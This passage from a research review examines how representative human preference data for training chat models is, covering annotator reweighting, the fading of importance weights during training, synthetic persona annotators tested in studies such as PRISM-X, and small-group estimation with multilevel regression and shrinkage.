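GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, and it agreed with hand labels only 86% of the time on one contrast and 78% on the other. But the same model assessed every set of answers, so its errors are unlikely to explain the improvement. A more serious limitation is that a model asked for diverse answers will vary the values it associates with diversity. If a group differs from others in some other way, the answer that group prefers could still be missing.

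Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators. At least 10 people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also see how opinion splits on a single prompt, which they mostly can't do with PRISM.

Even if the pool of annotators is perfectly weighted and every kind of answer is present, the mix of answers a developer generates can change which one wins. Shirali and colleagues show that when people's preferences differ, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative in the dataset. Adding more copies of a third answer can therefore change which of two others ranks higher. Using Borda counts for 1,519 Pew survey questions, they found that changing the mix of options could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions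 and the top option for 9%.

### Weights that fade during training

Unlike a survey average, a trained network doesn't always change when its data are reweighted. A small model can't fit every record, so the weights influence where it makes errors. A network large enough to fit every record has no such trade-off. It can predict every judgment correctly, then keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores. A larger weight makes the network fit a record sooner, but may not change the eventual result of training.

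In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photos of cats from photos of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights they tried. By contrast, removing some images of one class had a lasting effect. For preference data, this suggests that dropping some over-represented annotators would have a more lasting effect than giving them less weight.

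*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains formally why the effect of the weights fades. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as long as they eventually settle. In a small demonstration with five images of a handwritten zero and one image of a handwritten one, weighted and unweighted training converged to the same parameters.

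Their proofs cover linear models and extremely wide networks that train for a very long time. For the logistic loss, which reward models and DPO use, the result without regularisation covers only linear models. The theory shows that fading can happen, and Byrd and Lipton's experiments show that it does happen in some ordinary networks. Neither establishes how quickly it would happen in a chat model.

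Stopping training early preserves the effect of the data weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can also restore some of that effect, as can batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Zhai and colleagues proved that an L2 penalty makes a meaningful difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The size of the correction therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which cannot be set from population shares.

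DPO's own penalty doesn't solve the problem. Its strength, β, rescales the gap between a pair's two answers, but the model can still lower the loss by widening that gap.

### Does this matter for one or two passes of DPO?

Weights probably lose little of their effect during ordinary fine-tuning. Byrd and Lipton tested BERT, a language model that developers typically fine-tune for three or four passes over the data, on recognising paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the effect took more than 100 passes to settle.

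DPO can fit its data faster than that, but two passes are usually too few. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on preference pairs, 20% of which had deliberately flipped labels. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69. After four passes, the model's training loss was 0.33, so it was still some way from fitting all its data. After eight, the loss was 0.11, but the model was increasingly fitting the false labels, and its accuracy on new pairs had fallen from 57% to 54%.

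Larger models may reach this point sooner. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports that a model with 33 billion parameters improved much more slowly after its second pass of DPO, and interprets this as a sign of overfitting. None of these DPO experiments varied the weights on annotators, so they are indirect evidence. Still, fading probably doesn't explain the Soft Panel's small gain, since that model saw each pair only twice.

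The weights also keep their effect when people disagree over the same pair. If two people judge a pair differently, no network can fit both judgments. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the weighted share, 64% in the example, however long training continues. This applied to the tweets in the PAIR experiment because each had several labels. It mostly doesn't apply to PRISM, so a large enough network could memorise each judgment separately.

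Memorisation could weaken a correction in another way, even if the weights don't fade. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. They compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training data. They kept each person's pairs together, so an unseen pair always came from an unseen person.

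In the English part of Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these people came from a second wave of recruitment meant to add less educated annotators. Differences in their English or in the topics they discussed did not explain the result. The reward models could learn these annotators' judgments, but what they learned carried over poorly to other people in the same group.

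Recruiting more of an under-represented group therefore didn't ensure that the reward model learned the group's preferences in general. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test weights, but giving these annotators more weight could have a similarly limited effect. The reward model might fit their judgments more closely without better predicting what others like them would choose. The evidence is limited because the main experiments used a one-billion-parameter model and left each pair out only five times.

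The results for PRISM suggest why an unusual group's preferences might be especially hard to learn. The reward models tended to predict that people would prefer longer answers. They correctly predicted choices of very short answers mostly when those choices were in the training data. If a group likes short answers more than most people do, up-weighting its members in the data could teach the reward model those members' past choices, while it still predicts that the rest of the group wants long answers.

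## How are synthetic annotators made, and how closely do they match people?

Reweighting can't help when a group is missing from the annotator pool altogether, because there are no responses from that group to reweight. Synthetic annotators can fill the gap, but only with a language model's predictions of what the missing people would choose. In the closest test on chat preferences so far, GPT-4o role-played real participants and ranked four chat models in nearly the same order as the participants did. But it was only modestly better than chance at matching individual participants' choices, and tests of newer models on other kinds of questions have found related problems.

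### From a census record to a preference record

Suppose a developer wants to know how older Americans would choose between a cautious and a direct answer to a medical question. The developer draws a combination of traits from census records, such as a 68-year-old widow in rural Ohio who left school at 18, and writes a persona prompt, which instructs a model to answer as that person would. They show the model the question and both answers, ask which one the person would prefer, and store the choice in the same format as a human annotator's. They can repeat this with other combinations of traits to build a pool of any size and make-up. They can also use a real person's profile instead of census traits.

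The idea of synthetic annotators comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short life stories based on the traits of real respondents to American surveys and had it answer as those people. They called the result a silicon sample. The simulated votes correlated with the respondents' actual votes at 0.90 to 0.94, though the correlation was weak among independents. They didn't claim the model could reproduce any particular individual.

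Voting is an unusually favourable case. The life stories included people's party, which nearly determines how most Americans vote, and the result was weak for independents because their affiliation doesn't. As Hu and Collier's regressions showed, traits and attitudes explain most of the variation in presidential votes, but annotators' traits explain little of the variation in their ratings of text. A persona prompt therefore gives the model much less information for predicting preference ratings than for predicting votes.

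*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic personas to make preference data. The team built profiles from individual US Census Bureau records, which preserve combinations of traits that published totals lose. GPT-4 discarded about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. The team added personality scores, values and quirks, and GPT-4 filled in details such as lifestyle. The resulting 1,586 personas were combined with 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 had classed as controversial.

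To build each pair, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit the persona's values. The dataset records the rewrite as the preferred answer in all 317,200 pairs, on the assumption that the persona would always prefer it. When GPT-4 later judged the pairs as the persona, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. This shows that GPT-4's judgments are consistent with its own rewrites, but it can't show that real people with those traits would agree.

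The team also compared the models with humans. Eighty people each imitated one of 20 personas and chose between answers to ten questions. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But because these people were also imitating personas, they may have relied on the same stereotypes as GPT-4. A student playing a retired farmer could agree with GPT-4 even if real retired farmers would choose differently.

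Another of their results suggests that models can treat a trait as irrelevant even when it is linked to real users' preferences. The models wrote better personalised answers when they first summarised the parts of the persona relevant to the question, but age was among the traits that these summaries dropped most often. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, people's preferences among chat models varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity.

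### Do persona sets match the population?

Developers no longer need to build personas themselves. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) introduced a free collection based on US census data, which the company described as the first open set of personas aligned to real-world traits. The collection now has about 53 million personas covering seven countries, according to NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*.

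NVIDIA builds each persona in four stages. It draws scores for five personality traits, then draws demographic traits from a statistical model fitted to census tables and other official records. The statistical model keeps realistic links between traits, so it should avoid impossible combinations such as a three-year-old surgeon. A language model then writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, and a further language model call turns everything into nine short descriptions, such as how the person travels or handles money.

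NVIDIA uses the personas to vary the prompts in its training data, to play users in simulated tasks and to write requests that a model should refuse. It doesn't mention using them to judge preferences. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) came closer to that, using 1,000 of the American personas to simulate interactions from which an assistant could learn people's preferences, but it treated the personas' traits as background and not as the users' true preferences.

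Synthetic personas can match a population's demographics very closely. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared the million records in the Korean set with official statistics on sex, age and province. The share of any group defined by these traits differed from the April 2026 population register by at most 1.81 percentage points. For example, people aged 70 and over made up 15.2% of the personas and 16.3% of the register. The difference from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was at most 0.56 points.

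Much of the difference between those two figures arose because the real population aged. The register changed by 1.6 points between January 2025 and April 2026, while the personas stayed the same. Users can correct for this with the survey methods described earlier. Post-stratification needed weights of only 0.87 to 1.24 and removed the discrepancy completely.

The million weighted records would have an effective sample size of about 998,000 by Kish's formula. No pool of human annotators comes close to that, but effective sample size doesn't measure the quality of the judgments. Song and Hong call a demographic match necessary but not sufficient, since the responses within each group can still be wrong. They also cite an earlier audit by Bae (2026), which found that matching each trait separately didn't guarantee realistic combinations of traits that NVIDIA had treated as independent.

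### A prediction, not an observation

Argyle and colleagues expressed silicon sampling as a product of two parts, and their formula shows what a synthetic pool can and can't contribute. Applied to preferences, it is

estimated share preferring A = Σ P(t) × M(A | t)

Here t is a combination of traits, P(t) is its share of the population, and M(A | t) is how often the model picks A when prompted with those traits. A good persona set gets P(t) right. M(A | t) depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training, and the calculation uses no new person's answers. Statisticians call this imputation, which means filling in a missing value with a prediction.

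Imputation is a respectable method, and a language model could be a good tool for it. Models learn from vast amounts of writing by and about all kinds of people, including many who would never sign up for annotation work. But the estimate is wrong by

Σ P(t) × (M(A | t) − H(A | t))

where H(A | t) is the share of real people with those traits who prefer A. A large synthetic sample doesn't reduce this error. Suppose 70% of older people prefer the cautious answer, and older personas choose it 90% of the time. After 10,000 synthetic judgments, the usual margin of error would be under one percentage point, with the estimate for older people still 20 points too high.

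A fully synthetic pool depends on the model's predictions about each group being right on average, rather than on ignorability. Either assumption can fail without any sign in the data.

Imperfect synthetic annotators can still be better than leaving a group out. Suppose the population is half younger and half older, 40% of younger people and 70% of older people prefer the cautious answer, and the pool has no older annotators. The true overall rate is 55%, but the pool alone gives 40%. Adding older personas that choose the cautious answer 90% of the time gives 65%, which is 10 points off instead of 15. The estimate improves because the model's error about older people (20 points) is smaller than the real gap between the two groups (30 points).

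The same personas would make the estimate worse if the groups were more alike. In the earlier example, 46% of younger and 58% of older people prefer caution. Leaving out the older group gives 46%, six points below the true figure of 52%. Using the personas' 90% for the older group gives 68%, 16 points too high. Most of the demographic differences in text judgments described so far are small, so a model must predict a group's preferences fairly accurately to do better than ignoring the difference.

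### The PRISM-X experiment

*PRISM-X* tested synthetic annotators against the people they were meant to represent. In September 2025, the researchers brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, about two years after the participants had first rated answers. Each person compared four chat models without knowing which was which:

- Meta's Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, with no further training.
- The same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences pooled together.
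- A personalised version, which also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's own ratings.
- A Llama model with a prompt describing the participant, based either on demographics or on a summary of their PRISM data.

In each of four rounds, the participant wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four answers, talked to all the models for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated them. One round was open, one was about the participant's values, one about a controversial subject and one about their emotional wellbeing.

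Participants preferred the models trained on human preferences. They chose the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After the conversation, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points and the pooled model 4.3 points above the original on a 100-point scale. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on other people's preferences, and tailoring the model to the individual added only 1.5 points.

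This small gain suggests that the participants mostly wanted similar things, at least within the range these models could offer. It may also understate individual differences, because a model trained on pooled data can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. The prompted model did worst, but its answers were the shortest. Once the researchers adjusted for length, it was no longer significantly less likely than the original model to be people's first choice.

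The team then repeated the experiment with simulated participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, their description of how an AI system should behave and their account of their own values, which is far more than a census record provides. The descriptions dated from 2023, but 92% of the returning participants agreed that theirs still reflected what they wanted, so out-of-date profiles probably explain little of the results that follow.

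In one version of the task, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the real participant's conversation with each. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations with them. The researchers compared the rankings in 1,855 rounds by 497 people.

| | GPT-4o judging the person's conversations | GPT-4o holding its own conversations | The participants themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
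| Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | 0.99 | 0.98 | Not applicable |
| Agreement with the person's ranking (Kendall's tau) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite model as the person | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Model shown first ranked best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% |
| Model shown last ranked best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% |

The correlations near 1 are encouraging for a developer who only wants to know which model people like most, but they come from just four models. When GPT-4o judged the human conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, reversing people's top two. People separated those two only narrowly, so the mistake is easy to make, but many training decisions involve differences about that small.

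GPT-4o could also have got the overall order right without learning anything from the profiles. The two fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and GPT-4o's rankings favoured length about as much as people's did. Every simulation used a profile, so the experiment didn't test how well GPT-4o would do without information about the person.

Kendall's tau measures agreement with individuals. For each round it is

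τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / 6

because four models make six pairs. A random ranking scores 0 on average. With no ties, a tau of 0.22 means putting about 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant, and 0.11 means about 56%. For comparison, the reward model that Chen and colleagues trained on PRISM ratings ordered 65.8% of unseen pairs correctly with no information about the individual. The tasks are too different for a direct contest, but 61% isn't obviously more than a good generic judge would manage.

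The participants' own score of 0.57 is an imperfect upper limit. It compares each person's ranking with their ratings from moments apart in the same round, and people would probably agree with themselves less if they repeated the task a month later. The comparison also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage in its second role, because its conversations were different from the participant's and a model could have responded well in one and badly in the other. But people's inconsistency can't account for most of the gap when GPT-4o judged the same conversations that the participant had rated.

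### Position, flattery and sameness

The order in which the models appeared affected GPT-4o's choices far more than people's. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best six times as often as the last. The researchers had shuffled the order, which kept this bias from favouring any particular model overall but turned it into noise. If position alone decided a third of the judgments between two answers, a real 70% preference would show up as about 63%, and a reward model would learn too small a gap between the answers.

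Like people, GPT-4o also favored flattering answers and longer ones. Synthetic annotators of this kind therefore wouldn't remove these biases from preference data, and could make them harder to notice, because the simulated judgments would agree with the human ones.

Its conversations were much less realistic than its rankings. The simulated users often raised familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people raised subjects such as abortion, Israel and Palestine, and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated users also differed from one another far less than real ones did, especially when they talked about their emotional wellbeing.

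The simulated users were also much more flattering than people. An automated grader scored their messages at 3.4 out of 10 for flattery and excessive agreement, compared with 1.2 for people's messages. For naturalness, they scored 2.3, compared with 7.3 for people's. They often repeated phrases from the profile instead of talking as that person might. As a result, the chat models gave them more flattering and more opinionated answers than they gave people. When people flattered the model, its next message became more flattering, but when simulated users did so, its next message became slightly less flattering.

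Simulated conversations can therefore bring back another of the faults in preference data described at the start. Even if GPT-4o judged every answer exactly as the real person would, the questions might be ones that person would never ask. Collecting the prompts from people and simulating only the judgments avoids part of this problem, and was also more accurate in PRISM-X.

The researchers caution that they tested a common but simple method, giving GPT-4o a written profile, and that more advanced simulators might do better. For example, some developers now train models specifically to imitate users or to stay in character over a long conversation.

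### Do better models and richer personas help?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so later models might not share its failures. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 on 29 studies in which 2,073 people had chosen between visual designs, such as app layouts. In the standard version, the prompt described the whole audience, and the model generated 20 respondents at a time. The simulated respondents' most popular design was also the most popular among people in 53% of the 78 tasks for GPT-4.1 and 65% for GPT-5.2. This difference of about ten tasks could be due to chance.

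Describing the audience to GPT-4.1 made no detectable difference to how well its votes matched people's. Its votes differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks when the personas included age, education, personality and experience, and in 46% when the personas were generic. Its successes must therefore have come mostly from predicting which designs people generally like.

Simulating one individual at a time, which is how a developer would normally create synthetic annotators, was far worse. It produced significant differences in 91% of tasks because the personas nearly all picked the same few designs. The study concerns images instead of text, and its researchers have an interest in the result because they work with UXtweak, a company that sells research on real users. Still, more studies of chat preferences should compare detailed personas with featureless ones.

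Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that adding detail to personas could make predictions less accurate. In marketing tasks, personas with only an age and a gender predicted people's behaviour with 61.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 52.7% with detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% with those written by experts. The researchers also compared models' internal numerical representations of different personas. In one large model, adding education, decision style and background brought these representations about a third closer together. Those of the most detailed personas were about 60% closer together than those of the simplest, and those of Nemotron personas were closer still.

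When a language model invents a persona's hobbies and ambitions, it can make the description more vivid, but it adds no information about the real people with that persona's demographics. Such details are therefore unlikely to improve predictions much.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested whether simulated people give realistic combinations of answers, and found that stronger models did modestly better. Six models each generated respondents who answered 100 questions from two American surveys. For each real person, the researchers measured the distance to the most similar simulated person, then compared these distances with those between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse.

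The language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey. Simulated respondents whose answers were each drawn independently from the real percentages scored better, at 1.16 and 1.25. The comparison isn't fair because that method had access to the real answers, but a language model should be able to add sensible combinations of opinions, which independent draws lack. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally did somewhat better than the smaller models, as did models that saw all of a simulated person's earlier answers. None of the language models matched a statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions.

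To estimate how many people prefer one answer to another, a developer only needs synthetic annotators to give the right percentage for that pair. It matters more that each annotator resembles a realistic individual when the data is used for personalisation or to train separate reward models for different kinds of people.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) also used GPT-5.4 and compared a quick method of generating respondents with a slower one. The quick method was at least as accurate, but the respondents from both methods differed meaningfully from the human sample. Newer models have since overtaken all those used in these studies, so a current model might simulate people better.

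### Opinions that follow too closely from traits

Several of these problems may arise because a language model trained to follow instructions tends to give the most likely answer every time, even when people are divided. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked to draw one of two outcomes gave the same one in all 200 attempts, even though it correctly answered 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution.

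If persona prompts work this way, people with the same traits will all appear to agree. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this when Llama 2, a model from 2023, labeled hate speech in tweets about Brexit. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, the six human annotators scored 0.35 and the personas scored between 0.55 and 0.81. Classifiers trained on the personas' labels also did worse when tested on human labels.

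A synthetic persona's traits can seem to determine its opinions. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey of American adults on 52 attitude questions. The personas' opinions were much easier to predict from one another than real people's were. Controlling for demographic traits removed far more of this predictability in the personas than in people.

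In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured the same distortion one trait at a time, using two Claude and two Llama models. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, and often more.

They also tested the models against a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On US attitudes, the models at best tied with it. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest simple method. These simple methods need real answers from the group being predicted, so they can't help when a group is entirely missing from the data. But if a developer has enough judgments from a group, these results give little reason to replace them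 with simulated ones.

### When simulated answers are accurate

The same study found that the models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, and other work supports this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. A model writes a free-text reaction to a product, and software converts it to a rating by comparing it with reference statements, so the model doesn't have to pick a single number. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by people's intention to buy at about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer twice, and its ratings had a realistic spread.

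Including traits in the prompt can also improve simulated answers. For the European Social Survey, adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, although accuracy varied a lot between questions. The paper also cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results.

A more demanding approach builds each simulated person from an interview with a real one. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, Park and colleagues did this with Americans and predicted their answers to other questions well, though the simulated sample might still misrepresent how attitudes are related. This is probably the most promising way to simulate an individual, but it requires finding and interviewing that person, so by itself it doesn't add the people missing from an annotator pool.

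An accurate overall average does not by itself show that synthetic annotators can stand in for a missing group. In the earlier example, 46% of younger people and 58% of older people prefer the cautious answer. If every persona gave its group's majority choice, no younger persona would choose caution and every older one would. A fully synthetic pool would then put support for the cautious answer at 50%, close to the true 52%, because the errors for the two groups nearly cancel. But if a developer had real judgments from younger people and simulated only the older ones, the estimate would be 73%.

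## How well can either method estimate a small group?

Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators belong to a group that makes up 4% of the target population, and five of the ten prefer the cautious answer. The estimate for the group is 50%, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.31

or 31 points either way. Post-stratification gives each of the ten a weight of 4, but the estimate for the group is still five out of ten, with the same margin. The weights only change how much the group counts in the overall average. Its noise now adds up to 1.2 points of error there (4% of 31) instead of 0.3.

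A developer who only wants the overall average can accept this uncertainty. But training a separate reward model for the group, or checking whether the finished model suits the group's members, requires an estimate for the group itself. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would require 96 people from the group, which means 9,600 annotators in total if recruitment stays the same.

Small groups are often combinations of traits, such as older rural women, and raking on each trait separately can give these combinations the wrong share of the weighted sample, as it did with younger men in the earlier example. Similarly, the weights in the Cooperative Election Study, a very large American survey, make the whole sample resemble US adults but don't do the same for groups within it. Soler, in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, reweighted several groups using official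 figures on who belongs to them. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose from 48% to 57% among federal employees but fell by only one point among blood donors. No election result exists for federal employees alone, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point change is an improvement.

### Borrowing from other groups

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) is the usual survey method for estimating small groups. It draws on the answers of everyone who shares some of a group's traits. For one pair of AI answers, it would work like this:

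1. The developer divides the population into every combination of the chosen traits, called cells, and gets the size of each cell from a census. The sexes, age bands, education levels, racial groups and regions in the raking example make 2,700 cells.
2. A regression predicts the log-odds of preferring answer A as an overall level plus one adjustment each for the person's sex, age, education, race and region. This requires 27 adjustments instead of 2,700 separate percentages.
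3. The regression treats the adjustments for a trait, such as the nine for region, as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the width of the curve from the data. This pulls adjustments that rest on few people towards zero.
4. The developer uses the regression to predict the preference in every cell, including the empty ones.
5. The estimate for any group is the average of its cells, weighted by their population.

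Statisticians call the pull in the third step shrinkage. In the simplest case, with one set of groups, it is

estimate = w × the group's own average + (1 − w) × the overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true preferences between groups, and V is the sampling variance of the group's own average. Suppose eight of the ten annotators prefer the cautious answer, the overall average is 50%, and τ is 10 points. V is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, so w is 0.01 / 0.035, or 29%. The estimate is 0.29 × 80% + 0.71 × 50%, or about 59%. (This calculates V as if the group were evenly split, because ten people are too few to trust the 80%. Using 80% would give an estimate of 62%.)

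The group's own answers count for more as it grows. The table shows what happens if 80% of the group's annotators always prefer caution.

| Annotators in the group | Weight on their own average | Estimate | Margin without shrinkage | Margin with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 59% | 31 points | 17 points |
| 40 | 62% | 68% | 15 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 80% | 74% | 10 points | 9 points |
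| 400 | 94% | 78% | 5 points | 5 points |

On average, shrinkage reduces error. If groups truly vary by 10 points, relying only on the average of ten annotators from a group gives a typical error of 16 points. That is worse than ignoring them and using the overall average, which gives a typical error of 10 points. The shrunk estimate gives 8.

But the shrinkage that provides this stability biases estimates for groups that really are unusual, whose members have the most to gain from being represented accurately. If 80% of everyone in the group prefers caution, samples of ten will produce shrunk estimates of about 59% on average, which is 21 points too low. The margin around 59% reaches only to about 75%, so it excludes the true figure. The estimates are this far off because, under the model's assumptions, groups rarely differ from the average by 30 points, and this group does.

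A full MRP model shrinks a small group's estimate towards a prediction based on the group's characteristics, rather than towards the overall average. If older people, rural people and women all lean towards caution, it predicts that older rural women are more cautious still. But it will miss anything peculiar to that combination unless the developer adds a term for it, and with few annotators the model will shrink that term heavily towards zero.

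### A success and a warning

The best-known success of MRP is a forecast of the 2012 US presidential election. In *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) surveyed people through the Xbox games console. The respondents were 93% male and 65% under 30, while the electorate was 47% male and 19% under 30. After adjustment with MRP, the estimates agreed with those from large representative polls.

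The Xbox poll had two advantages that most preference datasets lack. Its respondents had reported how they voted in 2008, which is an excellent predictor of how someone will vote four years later. The poll was also large enough that even its under-represented groups included many people. Women made up only 7% of the roughly 350,000 respondents, but that was still more than 20,000 women.

Buttice and Highton (2013) were less optimistic in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* They estimated opinion in US states from samples of typical national survey size, using a wider range of questions than earlier tests. Accuracy varied substantially between questions, and they concluded that the conditions MRP needs will not always hold. Information about each state that predicts its opinions, such as how it voted in the last election, helps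 a great deal.

Preferences between AI answers have no obvious equivalent. Demographics explain only a few per cent of the disagreement in the studies of text ratings described earlier, and no official statistic tracks what a group wants from a chat model. With a small pool and weak predictors, MRP will give every group an estimate close to the overall average. A developer could easily mistake these similar estimates for evidence that the groups agree.

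MRP also doesn't solve the ignorability problem, because it assumes that the annotators in each cell are typical of that cell. And it needs either many judgments of the same pair of answers or a way to combine evidence across pairs. SharedRep-RLHF is one attempt to combine evidence across pairs, using features learned from everyone's judgments to estimate a small group's preferences.

### Multilevel models of annotators

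*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) applied multilevel regression to safety ratings of a chatbot's replies by 252 people in the United States and India. The replies came from 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke bad answers. The last round of ratings matches part of *DICES Dataset* (2023), in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers flagged 19 raters as unreliable, leaving 104.

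With this many ratings per conversation, groups can be compared directly, but only roughly. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Of 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. The gap is 34 points, with a margin of error of about 27, so the true gap could be anywhere from 7 to 61 points. Few pairs of answers in a preference dataset have this many ratings.

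Combining many conversations helps only up to a point. Ten of the raters identified as Indigenous. If each rated about 350 conversations, they supplied about 3,500 ratings, but these reflect the views of only ten people. Unlike the POPQUORN analysis, the models by Homan and colleagues include a separate adjustment for each rater, so the uncertainty about a group depends on how many raters it contains.

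Race alone had no clear effect on the ratings, but race combined with gender did. The odds of giving a less safe rating were about 54% lower for East Asian women than for White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to choose something other than "safe". Weighting on race and gender separately could miss such differences. But the data included only 24 East Asian raters, counting both women and men. Letting the effect of race vary with other traits also raised the share of variation the predictors explained by only 1.6 percentage points, from 28.1% to 29.7%.

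These models also do little to shrink the estimates for demographic groups. They shrink the adjustments for individual raters and conversations, but race, gender and age enter as ordinary regression terms with only a loose prior, so a handful of raters can produce a striking result. Seven raters formed a category called "Other": four who were Middle Eastern or North African, two who preferred not to give their race, and one who chose "other". It is hard to say what population this group represents, yet the model estimated that their odds of choosing something other than "safe" were 2.6 times those of White raters, with an 89% chance that the difference was large.

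Homan and colleagues also report that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters. There were ten Indigenous raters, so when they are split by education, the smaller group has at most five people.

### Shrinking individual annotators

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, takes the idea further by treating each annotator as a group of one. People use rating scales differently. One person might give a decent answer 60 out of 100 and another 85. For each PRISM participant, Raj fitted a line that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating:

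rating = α × reward score + β

The slope α is how strongly the person's ratings respond to the score, and β is how generously the person rates in general. Some participants gave only six ratings, too few to estimate a line well, so Raj used the formula for w above to shrink both numbers towards the average.

Across 1,394 participants, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line per person, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the gain came from giving each person a separate line. Shrinkage mattered more when ratings were scarce. Individual lines with shrinkage beat the shared line once a person had given about five ratings, compared with about 20 without shrinkage. With about three ratings, they did worse than the shared line.

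Predictions improved for 71.9% of participants and got worse for 28.1%. Raj points out that the method shrinks estimates most for people with few ratings, so if members of under-represented groups also tend to rate fewer answers, it will remove more of what makes them different. The paper recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter.

Even a perfect version of this correction can't change which of two answers a person is predicted to prefer, as long as that person's line slopes upwards. Shrinkage made the predicted ratings more accurate, but it didn't recover any preference that the reward model had missed. The share of pairs in the right order was 68.3% both before and after.

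Raj also tested whether demographics could replace the individual lines. Of six traits, only gender was reliably related to how generous people were in general, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. A developer with ten annotators from a group may therefore learn more about those ten people than about the group.

### Unlimited personas

Synthetic annotators can make the sample from a small group as large as a developer wants, because simulating 10,000 older rural women is as easy as simulating ten. But a larger sample doesn't reduce the model's error about the group, so the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the size of that error.

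In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the best synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and used regressions on about 15,000 real interviews to give each record a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose each answer to 16 political questions. The study comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in synthetic polls doing badly. The comparison figures also come from Verasight's own panel.

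The synthetic poll's estimate of Donald Trump's approval was off by only 2.1 points, but its average error across all the questions was 6.6 points, and it was much larger within each party. A random sample of n people has an average error of about 0.4 / √n on an evenly split question. The last column of the table uses this formula to show how many randomly chosen people would give about the same error.

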